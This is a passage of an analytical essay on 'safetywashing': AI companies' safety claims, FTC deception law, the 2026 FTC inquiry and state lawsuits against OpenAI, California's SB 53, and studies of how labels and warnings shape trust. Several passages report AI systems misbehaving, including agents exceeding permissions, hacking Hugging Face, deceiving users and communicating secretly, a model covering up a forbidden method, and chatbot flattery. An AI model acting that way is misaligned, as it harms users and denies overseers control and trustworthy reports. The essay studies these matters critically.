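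But OpenAI had only recently added "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reported that every earlier filing contained the word, but the article's own list of the statements contradicts this. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the statements in all nine returns and found that OpenAI added "safely" only in the one for 2022. A different phrase, "safe AI technology", had been there from the start.

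| Tax year | What the mission statement said about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | OpenAI's goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | The same goal, and AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Nothing |

The removal of all this wording is a bigger change than the loss of one adverb. But the short 2025 version is almost the same as the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, where it is followed by a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which the Charter defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work). The 2024 return also still uses "safely benefits humanity" on its second page, where it explains why OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee.

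Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Ebrahim instead thought the changes signalled that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of product safety, and that people would find it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if it wasn't in the mission. The same statement also dropped the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return, and that deletion is stronger evidence for his argument about profit. Altman signed the tax return 20 days after OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares in the business.

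Ebrahim's point about accountability has some force, because the wording has a legal use. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a concession that directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. That should protect safety from commercial pressure, but the mission now refers to benefiting humanity without mentioning safety. Most people would think that benefiting humanity includes not endangering it, though a director might argue that a faster release benefits more people. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Safety and Security Committee keeps its role in overseeing the whole company, which probably matters more in practice than the word "safely" did.

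OpenAI also published new principles in 2026. If Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes them accurately, they contain fewer commitments by OpenAI and more suggestions for the whole industry. That would be a more serious loss than the missing word, because outsiders can check whether a company has kept its commitments but can't hold any particular company to a suggestion for the whole industry.

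### The language of care

Companies have also begun to describe their products and plans in terms of care. *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, July 2026) cites the references to genuine care and to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It also cites OpenAI's recommendation, in a policy paper, to move displaced workers into care jobs, and products that companies call "digital companions" or "wellbeing assistants".

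The essay's main objection is to "care-washing", in which a company or product sounds devoted to people's wellbeing while serving the company at their expense. A chatbot that seems caring may keep a lonely person talking when it would be kinder to encourage them to stop. It may also collect intimate details about someone's health and habits. Another objection is that people who accept that software can care may come to expect less human company for the old and sick. A third is that human caregivers, many of them women with little political power, may receive even less support if governments think AI can meet the need for care.

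The essay gives examples but no counts, so it can't establish how fast this language is spreading. The examples also differ in kind, since OpenAI's policy paper is about jobs for people, while Anthropic's constitution sets a goal for training Claude without claiming that the training succeeded. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues also acknowledge that AI can help caregivers and that the new language might bring care work more recognition.

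Care is harder to test than safety in the everyday sense. If a model gives someone instructions for a weapon, it was not safe in that conversation. But a claim that a model genuinely cares is about why it behaves as it does, and a warm reply is poor evidence of that. RLHF can teach a model to sound caring because raters like it, as the GPT-4o update taught a model to flatter. The essay suggests it is more useful to check whether a product sends people to human help, or encourages them to use it less, when that would be better for them. A company could measure this and publish the results, including how much use it lost by doing so.

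## Safety claims before regulators and courts, 2026

Studies of public documents can't show what a company knew when it wrote them. Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over its internal records. In October 2026, an American regulator demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety claim becomes a legal question when it might change what a customer buys or how they use it, or when a statute forbids false statements on the subject, so regulators and courts don't have to settle what "alignment" means.

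### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, set out a three-part test for deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). The statement was a letter to Congress and drew its principles from earlier cases. It is enforcement policy, not a statute, and two commissioners dissented.

1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived.
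2. The consumer it is likely to mislead is acting reasonably. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as children or the seriously ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond.
3. The point is material, which means that it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it. The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material.

The three-part test does not consider whether the company intended to mislead. This matters for safetywashing because critics can rarely prove that intent, while ambiguous claims that suit the company are common. If reasonable consumers understand a sentence in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false meaning, even if most people understood the other.

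Under the test, sellers also aren't responsible for every foolish misreading. The FTC gives the example of a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores puffery, which is praise so obviously exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously.

### Three kinds of claim

"Safety is our priority" is the hardest of the common claims to challenge, because it specifies no level or measure of safety and many readers will treat it as the sort of thing companies say. But context can make even a vague claim deceptive. The FTC once refused to excuse "electronic miracle" in advertising for a television antenna, because the phrase added weight to other exaggerated claims that the antenna was better than its rivals. A statement of opinion can also be deceptive if the company doesn't honestly hold that opinion. Internal messages in which managers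 agreed to skip a safety test to meet a launch date would therefore be useful evidence, though a company can give safety a high priority and still sometimes put something else first.

"Our most aligned model" is a comparison, so a customer can reasonably assume that the company has grounds for it. The FTC treats an objective claim without a reasonable basis as deceptive. A developer with good results from its own tests has some basis for ranking its own models. It would need much more evidence to rank a model against all others in the world, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

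The word "aligned" raises a separate difficulty because customers may interpret it differently. A software developer may understand that it refers to test scores, while someone using the model to manage their email may think the model will always stay within its instructions. The FTC can often work out an implied meaning from the advertisement itself, but for a technical word it might need a survey or expert testimony about how customers understand it.

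A company could answer that its system card explains the limits. That may not be enough, because the FTC recognises that reasonable people may read only the headline. It once accepted that the text of a contest advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text. People can, however, use a chatbot without opening its system card.

A stated test result, such as a fall in harmful errors from 22% to 2.4%, is the easiest claim to check. If the company invented the number or never ran the test, the case is simple. An accurate number can still mislead if the company leaves out important context. OpenAI reported in its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT that the model produced less toxic output than GPT-3, but this was true only when the prompt asked for respectful language. A customer who expected the improvement in all uses would have been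 wrong, and the difference might have mattered to them. But the FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would have been useful.

Vague praise thus carries less legal risk than a precise result, although the precise result tells readers far more.

Deception law also covers only part of what critics mean by safetywashing. It concerns claims that affect how people buy or use a product, as when a customer gives an AI agent access to a bank account because the company called it well aligned. The same claim could also lead a legislator to vote against an AI bill, or a student to decide that the control problem no longer needs researchers. Those effects may be more serious than a bad purchase, but a consumer-protection agency is not well placed to address them.

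The FTC is slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who disappoints customers will lose them. Chatbots are cheap and people use them every day, but users can't easily judge how a model would behave in a rare or dangerous situation. The risk of losing customers therefore gives companies little reason to describe that behavior accurately.

### The FTC's inquiry

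On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The agency had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The announcement came a day after technology executives signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation at the White House. In *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) called the inquiry the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI agents.

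Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that a spokesperson confirmed this but declined to comment further. The details come from an unnamed person who spoke to the news site Axios. According to Engadget's summary of that account, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, some marketing materials, and content about the companies' privacy policies. It also plans to question senior executives and to send demands to other companies later.

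The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is interested in what the companies told customers as well as in what went wrong. An agent that breaks out of a test may show that a company's safeguards were poor, but that does not itself deceive customers. To bring a deception case, the FTC would have to compare the incident with a claim the company made or a risk it failed to mention. The FTC may also want the incident records because it can act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive.

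When Keith (2026) described the investigation on 1 October in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. The agency's later demands show that it wanted evidence, which it would need whether or not the companies had done anything wrong.

### The states against OpenAI

On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). The count is nine if it includes Florida, which had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

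The October cases are similar, but each attorney general sued in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same claims. They will apply state consumer-protection laws, for which the FTC's test is only a rough guide.

**Most of the allegations concern harm to people who use ChatGPT.** The states say it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and encouraged users to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT urged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. OpenAI allegedly promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people, and misled users about how well it had tested the product, while weakening its safeguards for the sake of revenue.

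Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, as arguing that people trusted and relied on ChatGPT more because OpenAI had led them to see it as a responsible company with a safe product, and that this trust brought OpenAI more users, more personal data and more revenue. His argument is about materiality, or whether such assurances would matter to customers, and it is plausible for parents deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot. The states still have to prove which statements OpenAI made, what those statements led people to believe, and that the belief was false.

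**Other allegations concern AI agents that exceeded their instructions.** Kansas alleges that agents went online without permission, hacked other companies, deceived their users and developed secret ways to communicate. Idaho's filing refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Iowa had already led 15 states in demanding more openness from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

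These allegations are closer to the control problem, but they fit consumer law less easily. Hugging Face was not a ChatGPT customer misled by an advertisement, and the agents that attacked it came from an internal test. The incidents would help a deception case most if they showed that OpenAI's assurances about its testing were false when it made them. Otherwise, a court might see them as evidence of careless research that had little to do with what customers bought.

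In response to the allegations about harm to users, OpenAI spokesman Eric Porterfield told McLaughlin that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. He mentioned parental controls and reminders to take a break, and said that no system could be perfect (*States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, 2026). In response to the allegations about agents, OpenAI said that its review of "misaligned" models was continuing and had found no other case like the July attack, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

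"Industry-leading" is another relative claim, and it could be true even if every chatbot on the market were unsuitable for children. OpenAI also says that 90% of teenagers who use ChatGPT use it only for learning, building skills or productivity. But the lawsuits are mainly about vulnerable users, who could all be in the other 10%.

OpenAI has a stronger answer on timing, because some of the allegations may concern events before August, when it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with more protection around subjects such as suicide. The states reply that adding safeguards doesn't prove the product is now safe enough. Both could be right, since a court may have to decide separately whether OpenAI misled people in the past and whether to order it to stop.

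Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, and that some want OpenAI to delete data about minors. An order against misleading claims could affect safety language more than a fine would, because a judge would have to specify which claims OpenAI could no longer make. The allegations remain unproven, and Taylor and colleagues still described them as allegations on 4 December.

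Florida's case goes further by alleging that OpenAI knew of the dangers, concealed them and suppressed internal warnings. The complaint quotes safety statements from OpenAI's website and contrasts them with the harm that allegedly followed, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The Florida Attorney General's Office makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge, and all others "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not know them first hand. Proving that OpenAI deliberately hid what it knew will probably depend on the company's internal records.

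### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses catastrophic risk, which consumer law handles awkwardly. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a developer of the most powerful models must not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not make such statements about whether it follows its own published safety framework.

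The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The rule might well cover a false claim that a model could not escape its developer's control, but it would not cover a false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

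| | FTC's test for deception | SB 53's rule on statements |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the claim | Products and services | Catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also compliance with their own frameworks |
| Whose understanding matters | A reasonable consumer's | The law doesn't specify |
| Effect of an honest mistake | No general exemption | No violation if the statement was also reasonable |
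| Who can bring a case | The FTC | Only California's attorney general |

SB 53 could apply to a reassuring statement to journalists or legislators, because it doesn't require anyone to have bought anything. The FTC would find it hard to treat such a statement as deception of a consumer. But SB 53 exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption protects honest, reasonable disagreement about how dangerous a model is. It may also protect some ambiguous statements that suit the company, because the company can say that it sincerely meant the more defensible reading.

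*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, limits the penalty to $1 million per violation and applies it only to large developers. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million and no good-faith exemption, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments.

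### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its own safety framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and rated it "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

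OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

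The Midas Project also objected that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It argued too that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. SB 53 makes that fairly easy, since a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

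The accusation involves two possible violations. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, even if it says nothing about its compliance. It also breaks the law if it makes a misleading statement about its compliance, and OpenAI had told Nolan that it was "confident" it complied. If OpenAI's reading of the framework was wrong but reasonable, the good-faith exemption could excuse that statement. It would not excuse a failure to put the safeguards in place, because it covers only statements.

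The case also shows a weakness in enforcing frameworks that companies write for themselves. A company that drafts a vague commitment can later choose the reading that suits it more easily than a competitor that drafted a precise one. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that the law requires very little of companies, since they can choose their own plan and change it, as long as they follow it and are honest about it.

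California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed by December 2026, so the accusation against OpenAI remains unresolved.

### Whether liability discourages disclosure

Companies that can be punished for what they say about danger may say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the law gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. One contributor thought silence in interviews and blog posts would probably be safest, and worried most about statements that go against prevailing opinion. The law covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, so a company lawyer might reasonably advise an executive against publicly estimating the chance of disaster.

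The good-faith exemption reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. An executive who gives an honest estimate can't know in advance whether the attorney general or a judge will think it reasonable. Defending the statement would also take time and money, even if the company won.

SB 53 prevents large developers from staying completely silent about risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, so a company that hides a problem risks having its own staff expose it. But the public may learn less than the state does, because the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and companies can remove trade secrets and security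 details from what they publish.

The mandatory summaries also cover much less than the best system cards. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to describe how Mythos Preview covered up a forbidden method in an estimation problem, or OpenAI to publish how often Astra followed odd instructions about its written reasoning. Companies would probably cut such voluntary details first if their lawyers decided that every admission is a liability. The October lawsuits give the lawyers some reason to think so, because Kansas based part of its case on incidents that OpenAI had "recently admitted".

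So far there is little sign that SB 53 has made companies disclose less. Anthropic and OpenAI published their long and often unflattering cards for Mythos Preview and Astra after the law took effect, though they might have said more without it. The federal demands and most of the state lawsuits came later, so these cards can't show how companies will respond to them. Staying silent also carries legal risk. Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing risks, and Iowa's coalition complained in August about the company's lack of openness.

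The greater danger may be that companies replace precise claims with vague ones. Under the FTC's standard, a company that publishes a test result can face questions about the conditions it left out, while one that says it cares deeply about safety will usually face none. Regulators could reduce that incentive by focusing on headlines that promise more than the evidence supports, and by treating frank admissions in a system card as a reason for leniency. A company could then lower its legal risk by narrowing its headline to match its evidence, without removing anything from the card.

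## Whether safety language changes what people believe about progress

The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead without showing that anyone believed it. Critics of safetywashing usually make a stronger claim, that companies' language has led people to think AI safety is further along than it is. The two studies of company documents collected no evidence about what readers believe. No published experiment appears to test what people conclude when an AI company calls its model "aligned" or "safe". The nearest evidence comes from opinion polls and from experiments on certificates, warnings and safeguards.

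### How words could mislead

When the same word describes an easy task and a hard one, success at the easy task can make people more confident about the hard one. Suppose someone reads that alignment training stopped a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes, and a year later reads that companies will need alignment to control a superintelligence. Unless somebody explains the difference, it is natural to assume that the second task is well under way.

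Readers can also mistake a relative claim for an absolute one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50% of the situations in a hard test, and each new version cuts that rate by a tenth of its previous value. After five new versions the rate is still about 30%, but the company could truthfully have announced "our safest model yet" five times. A reader who saw only the announcements would probably think better of the model than one who saw the rate.

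Qualifications can disappear as a claim passes from a long report to a launch page, a news story and a headline. If the writer at each of those three steps keeps a qualification 70% of the time, it reaches the headline about a third of the time. Losing it doesn't always help the company, as Transformer's headline about Mythos Preview showed.

All of this assumes that readers believe the company. Some will ignore its claims or trust it less for making them. *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 participants, studied the trust seals that websites display. People who were sceptical of a seal mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected.

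### Experiments with certificates

Two papers have measured how a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy affects people's trust in it. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023) asked people to rate descriptions of AI systems, such as one that screens job applicants, first without a label and then with one. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum et al., 2026) reports three experiments that compared people who saw a label with people who did not. The experiments measured trust in a system's competence separately from emotional trust, which covers its goodwill and integrity.

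| Experiment | Participants | Gain in trust with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302, matched to the census | 9.1 points out of 100 for high-stakes systems, 6.6 for low-stakes ones |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128, recruited through social media and messages | On a 7-point scale: competence 0.95, emotional 0.84 |
| Second, simple label | 232 in the whole experiment, recruited the same way | Competence 2.06, emotional 1.53 |
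| Second, label listing seven principles | As above | Competence 2.63, emotional 1.97 |
| Third, label listing seven principles | 846, mostly in the UK | Emotional 0.99 |

Trust was consistently higher with a label, but the size of the difference varied. The first two experiments by de Almeida and colleagues used the same fictional hiring system and the same simple label, yet the gain in competence trust was more than twice as large in the second. In the third, people without a label read that the system "has not received a certification label", so some of the difference may reflect a loss of trust in the uncertified system. In Scharowski's study, everyone gave both ratings, so participants could guess what the researchers were looking for.

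Higher trust was also a reasonable response in these experiments. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a panel of experts had verified the system against set criteria, which, if true, would be a good reason to trust it more. The experiments show that people respond to such a signal, but not that it leaves them with a false belief.

The second experiment comes closest to testing the effect of wording alone. Compared with a label that only certified the system, a label that also listed the principles raised competence trust by a further 0.55 points and emotional trust by a further 0.41.

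Interviews by Scharowski and colleagues show how readers can misunderstand such words. They asked 12 people about a label that certified four things, including "security" and "fair user interaction". Eleven said the definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two said so about "fair user interaction". Some also worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". "Alignment" is at least as likely to mean one thing to the company and another to its customers.

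A company praising its own model is less credible than an outside certifier. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 86% of answers named a government or a non-governmental organization and only 5% a company. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The phrase "the world's most aligned model" is probably less persuasive than a certificate would be, and it probably persuades mainly people who already trust OpenAI.

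Safety-washing is usually compared to greenwashing, but the comparison holds only partly. The forum post that defined safety-washing cited a food-marketing survey in which claims about animal welfare or naturalness made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. That is evidence that reassuring words can sell products, though it relies on what shoppers said they would do. *AI-washing* (2025) applies the idea of greenwashing to companies that overstate or understate their use of AI, and examines how consumers judge them morally. It studies how people react to deception, whereas safety-washing does most of its harm when nobody notices it. A false belief about the control problem could also last longer than one about a company's emissions, because outsiders can measure emissions.

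### Whether a warning undoes the effect

Several experiments in 2026 gave people warnings about AI systems. The warnings changed people's opinions of the systems more than they changed anything else.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) assigned 2,610 people to see one of three warning labels or no label. The two labels that mentioned flattery lowered trust in the AI by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the AI less than someone who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warnings did little to stop the AI's advice from influencing people.

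*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested a much more specific warning that showed people the manipulative tactics an AI agent was using on them. The warning lowered their rating of the agent's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and their intention to rely on its advice by 0.52. It also reduced how much the agent changed their beliefs. Specific disclosures may therefore work where general ones don't.

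The other two experiments found a similar split. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about risk lowered people's trust in chatbots for health information but did not change their confidence in deciding when to rely on them. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), prompts about risk made users rate chatbot answers as less consistently correct without changing their overall trust. One user still trusted chatbots but was "more aware of when something may require a second look".

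These results suggest that a caveat in a system card would have limited effect even if every customer read it. They also suggest that people's trust ratings may not reliably predict what they will do.

Telling people that an AI system has safeguards may affect their support less than admitting that it has none. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people imagined working at a technology company whose largest AI model seemed to have subjective experience. They read that there were safeguards, that there were none, or nothing about safeguards. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support among the public was 0.25 with safeguards, −0.70 without them and 0.04 when the text didn't mention them. The gain of 0.21 from mentioning safeguards could be due to chance, but the loss of 0.74 from admitting that there were none is too large for that. A product launch is a very different situation,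 but if the same pattern holds there, a company would lose more support by admitting a gap in safety than it would gain by claiming to be safe.

Researchers could test the effect of safety language directly with a simple experiment. One group would read a launch announcement that calls a model "our most aligned yet", a second would read the same announcement with "misbehaved less often than our last model in our own tests" instead, and a third would read it with neither claim. The researchers could then ask a question from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) about whether people trust an AI's creators to "control all current and future versions" of it. They would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest that the study of flattery warnings considered meaningful. Any large AI company and many universities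 could easily afford this.

### What the polls show

Polls show widespread worry about AI, which suggests that safety language has not simply reassured the public. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

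This was not a sudden change. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, before the Hugging Face incident, though it worded the question differently. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. In July 2023, when OpenAI announced Superalignment, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of US voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The think tank behind that poll favours a cautious approach to AI, but later polls by other organizations are consistent with its result.

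Growing use of AI is poor evidence that Americans feel reassured about it, because they are using it more despite their worries. The share who never use it in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The following March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that use was rising while opinions of AI were getting worse.

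The polls are strong evidence that company language hasn't made most Americans complacent. But they can't rule out an effect, because nobody knows how worried people would be without that language. They also measure opinions about the pace of development, which people can dislike for many reasons. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common answer, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Only 17% of this group, or about 10% of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI. Someone who worries about jobs or about students becoming lazy could still believe that companies know how to control their models.

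Judging whether people are too optimistic also requires a standard for comparison. Hubinger of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI have both called alignment unsolved, but they are only two people. The best standard would be a broad survey of specialists, with the same questions as a survey of the public.

### Smaller audiences

The people whose beliefs matter most may be too few to appear in a national poll. A sample of 1,000 adults will rarely include an adviser to a legislative committee, yet a few such advisers can decide whether an AI bill survives.

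The evidence is strongest for buyers and users. In all three experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, labels raised people's stated intention to use an AI system. The increase was 1.1 points on the 7-point scale in the first experiment and more than 2 points in the second. Relative claims are also useful to buyers, who have to choose between models. A large company can pay someone to read the system cards, but a small one may have to rely on the launch page alone.

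Officials rely on summaries and also write some of their own. The statement from the 2025 AI summit in Paris referred to advancing "Trust and Safety". One forum critic objected that trust and safety are different, and that a company can win trust for a product that isn't safe. The statement shows that the vocabulary has spread to governments, but not that any official believed the control problem was closer to being solved. The argument that safety language changes what investors believe is still only a guess. A reassuring claim might make a lawsuit or a ban seem less likely to them, but they have a reason to check it because their money is at stake.

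New researchers are the most interesting case because many care about the control problem but could still spend years on something else. A critic complained to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety even when the work was IT support or product development. The charity removed one of the listings he had flagged. Scholl made a similar point in the comments on his own post. He thought people often concluded that making AI more capable would somehow help with safety merely because an organization's leaders expressed concern about it.

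### What researchers choose to work on

Safety language could also distort research without giving anyone a false belief about a particular model. Suppose a funder pays for 20 "alignment" projects. Ten try to make chatbots more truthful and polite, and each has an 80% chance of producing a publishable result. The other ten look for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't judge, and each has a 10% chance. The funder can expect about nine papers, eight of them from the easier projects. If it counts papers and moves all its money to the easier kind, it can expect 16 "alignment" papers the next year, but it will have stopped funding research on supervision.

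These numbers are invented, and a careful funder would ask what each project was for. But the pressure affects even people who know the difference, because measurable problems are easier to work on, as Chen and colleagues' choice of faults showed.

People who have worked in the field describe a similar drift in their own careers. The former European Parliament trainee who commented on Scholl's post wrote that he had looked for something that resembled a contribution to AI safety, without a clear idea of how it would help. He thought most people he had spoken to in AI policy were making a similar mistake. Many of them justified their work by indirect benefits, such as gaining influence or building the field. Another commenter, Bird Concept, spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI and gave it up after deciding it didn't really matter for alignment.

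An employee of Dan Hendrycks replied to the former trainee that indirect benefits are often very large and that people dismiss them too readily. His example was a billionaire who funded AI safety research with money from a cryptocurrency exchange, presumably the founder of FTX, which collapsed four months after the reply. The argument still has some merit. A broad label can attract money and students that a narrower one would not, and some of those students may later move to harder problems. Whether this outweighs the diversion depends on how many do, which we can't determine from a few forum comments.

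### Proposed remedies

Hendrycks meant his questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, to make researchers who claim to reduce catastrophic risk collect evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities. Bird Concept compared it to the safety forms psychology students fill in before an experiment, which most students adjusted just before the deadline to fit what they already planned to do. He pointed to a completed sheet for a forecasting paper, where the argument was that better forecasts would help political leaders settle factual questions and so cope with the upheaval AI might cause. He thought almost any AI paper could claim to reduce catastrophic risk with an argument that general.

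The same employee of Hendrycks had a good answer to this. Without the sheet, the researchers would still have told funders that the paper was relevant to safety, and could have changed the explanation to suit each listener. He also suggested requiring sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, so that other researchers would have no reason to invent a connection. The scheme depends on reviewers being willing to reject weak answers. A funder could show whether they do by publishing how often a sheet led it to refuse a grant. Reporting a benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues propose, would help reviewers because a number is harder to adjust than an explanation.

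The forum post that defined safety-washing recommended more precise words, outside review and public criticism of misleading claims. Precise words are the easiest of these to adopt, and they directly address the use of one name for several tasks. But "existential safety" could become as vague as "safety" once using it is profitable. One of Hendrycks's staff had already found "alignment" a slippery word, because alignment can improve without clearly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

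The same post also suggested standards and certification, but the experiments give reason for caution. If an outside label raises trust more than a company's own praise does, a bad label could also mislead people more. An auditor can certify that a company encrypts its data, but nobody yet knows how to certify that a system more capable than its auditors will stay under control. De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less, so a careful developer that refused to apply for a meaningless label could lose customers to one that had it.

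The history of consumer labels suggests how this might happen. A commenter on the forum post who had studied the Fair Trade movement said that after large companies became involved, standards seemed to weaken and weak certification schemes seemed to multiply. Scharowski and colleagues warn that too many labels confuse people, and recommend that labels include performance figures. They also note that people can't tell from a missing label whether a product failed its audit or never had one. A certificate that listed the behaviour tested, the failure rate and what the auditor couldn't test would avoid some of these problems, although few people would read all of it.

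A later, unfinished essay on the same forum predicts that such gradual remedies will fail because too many companies and politicians find the risks inconvenient. It recommends preparing policies in advance and pressing for them when an AI disaster makes governments willing to act. The Hugging Face incident was a modest test of this idea. Afterwards, a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, but the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same as in February. Having good policies ready is sensible whatever happens, but the plan remedies false confidence only after something has gone wrong, and if people can still correct the problem.
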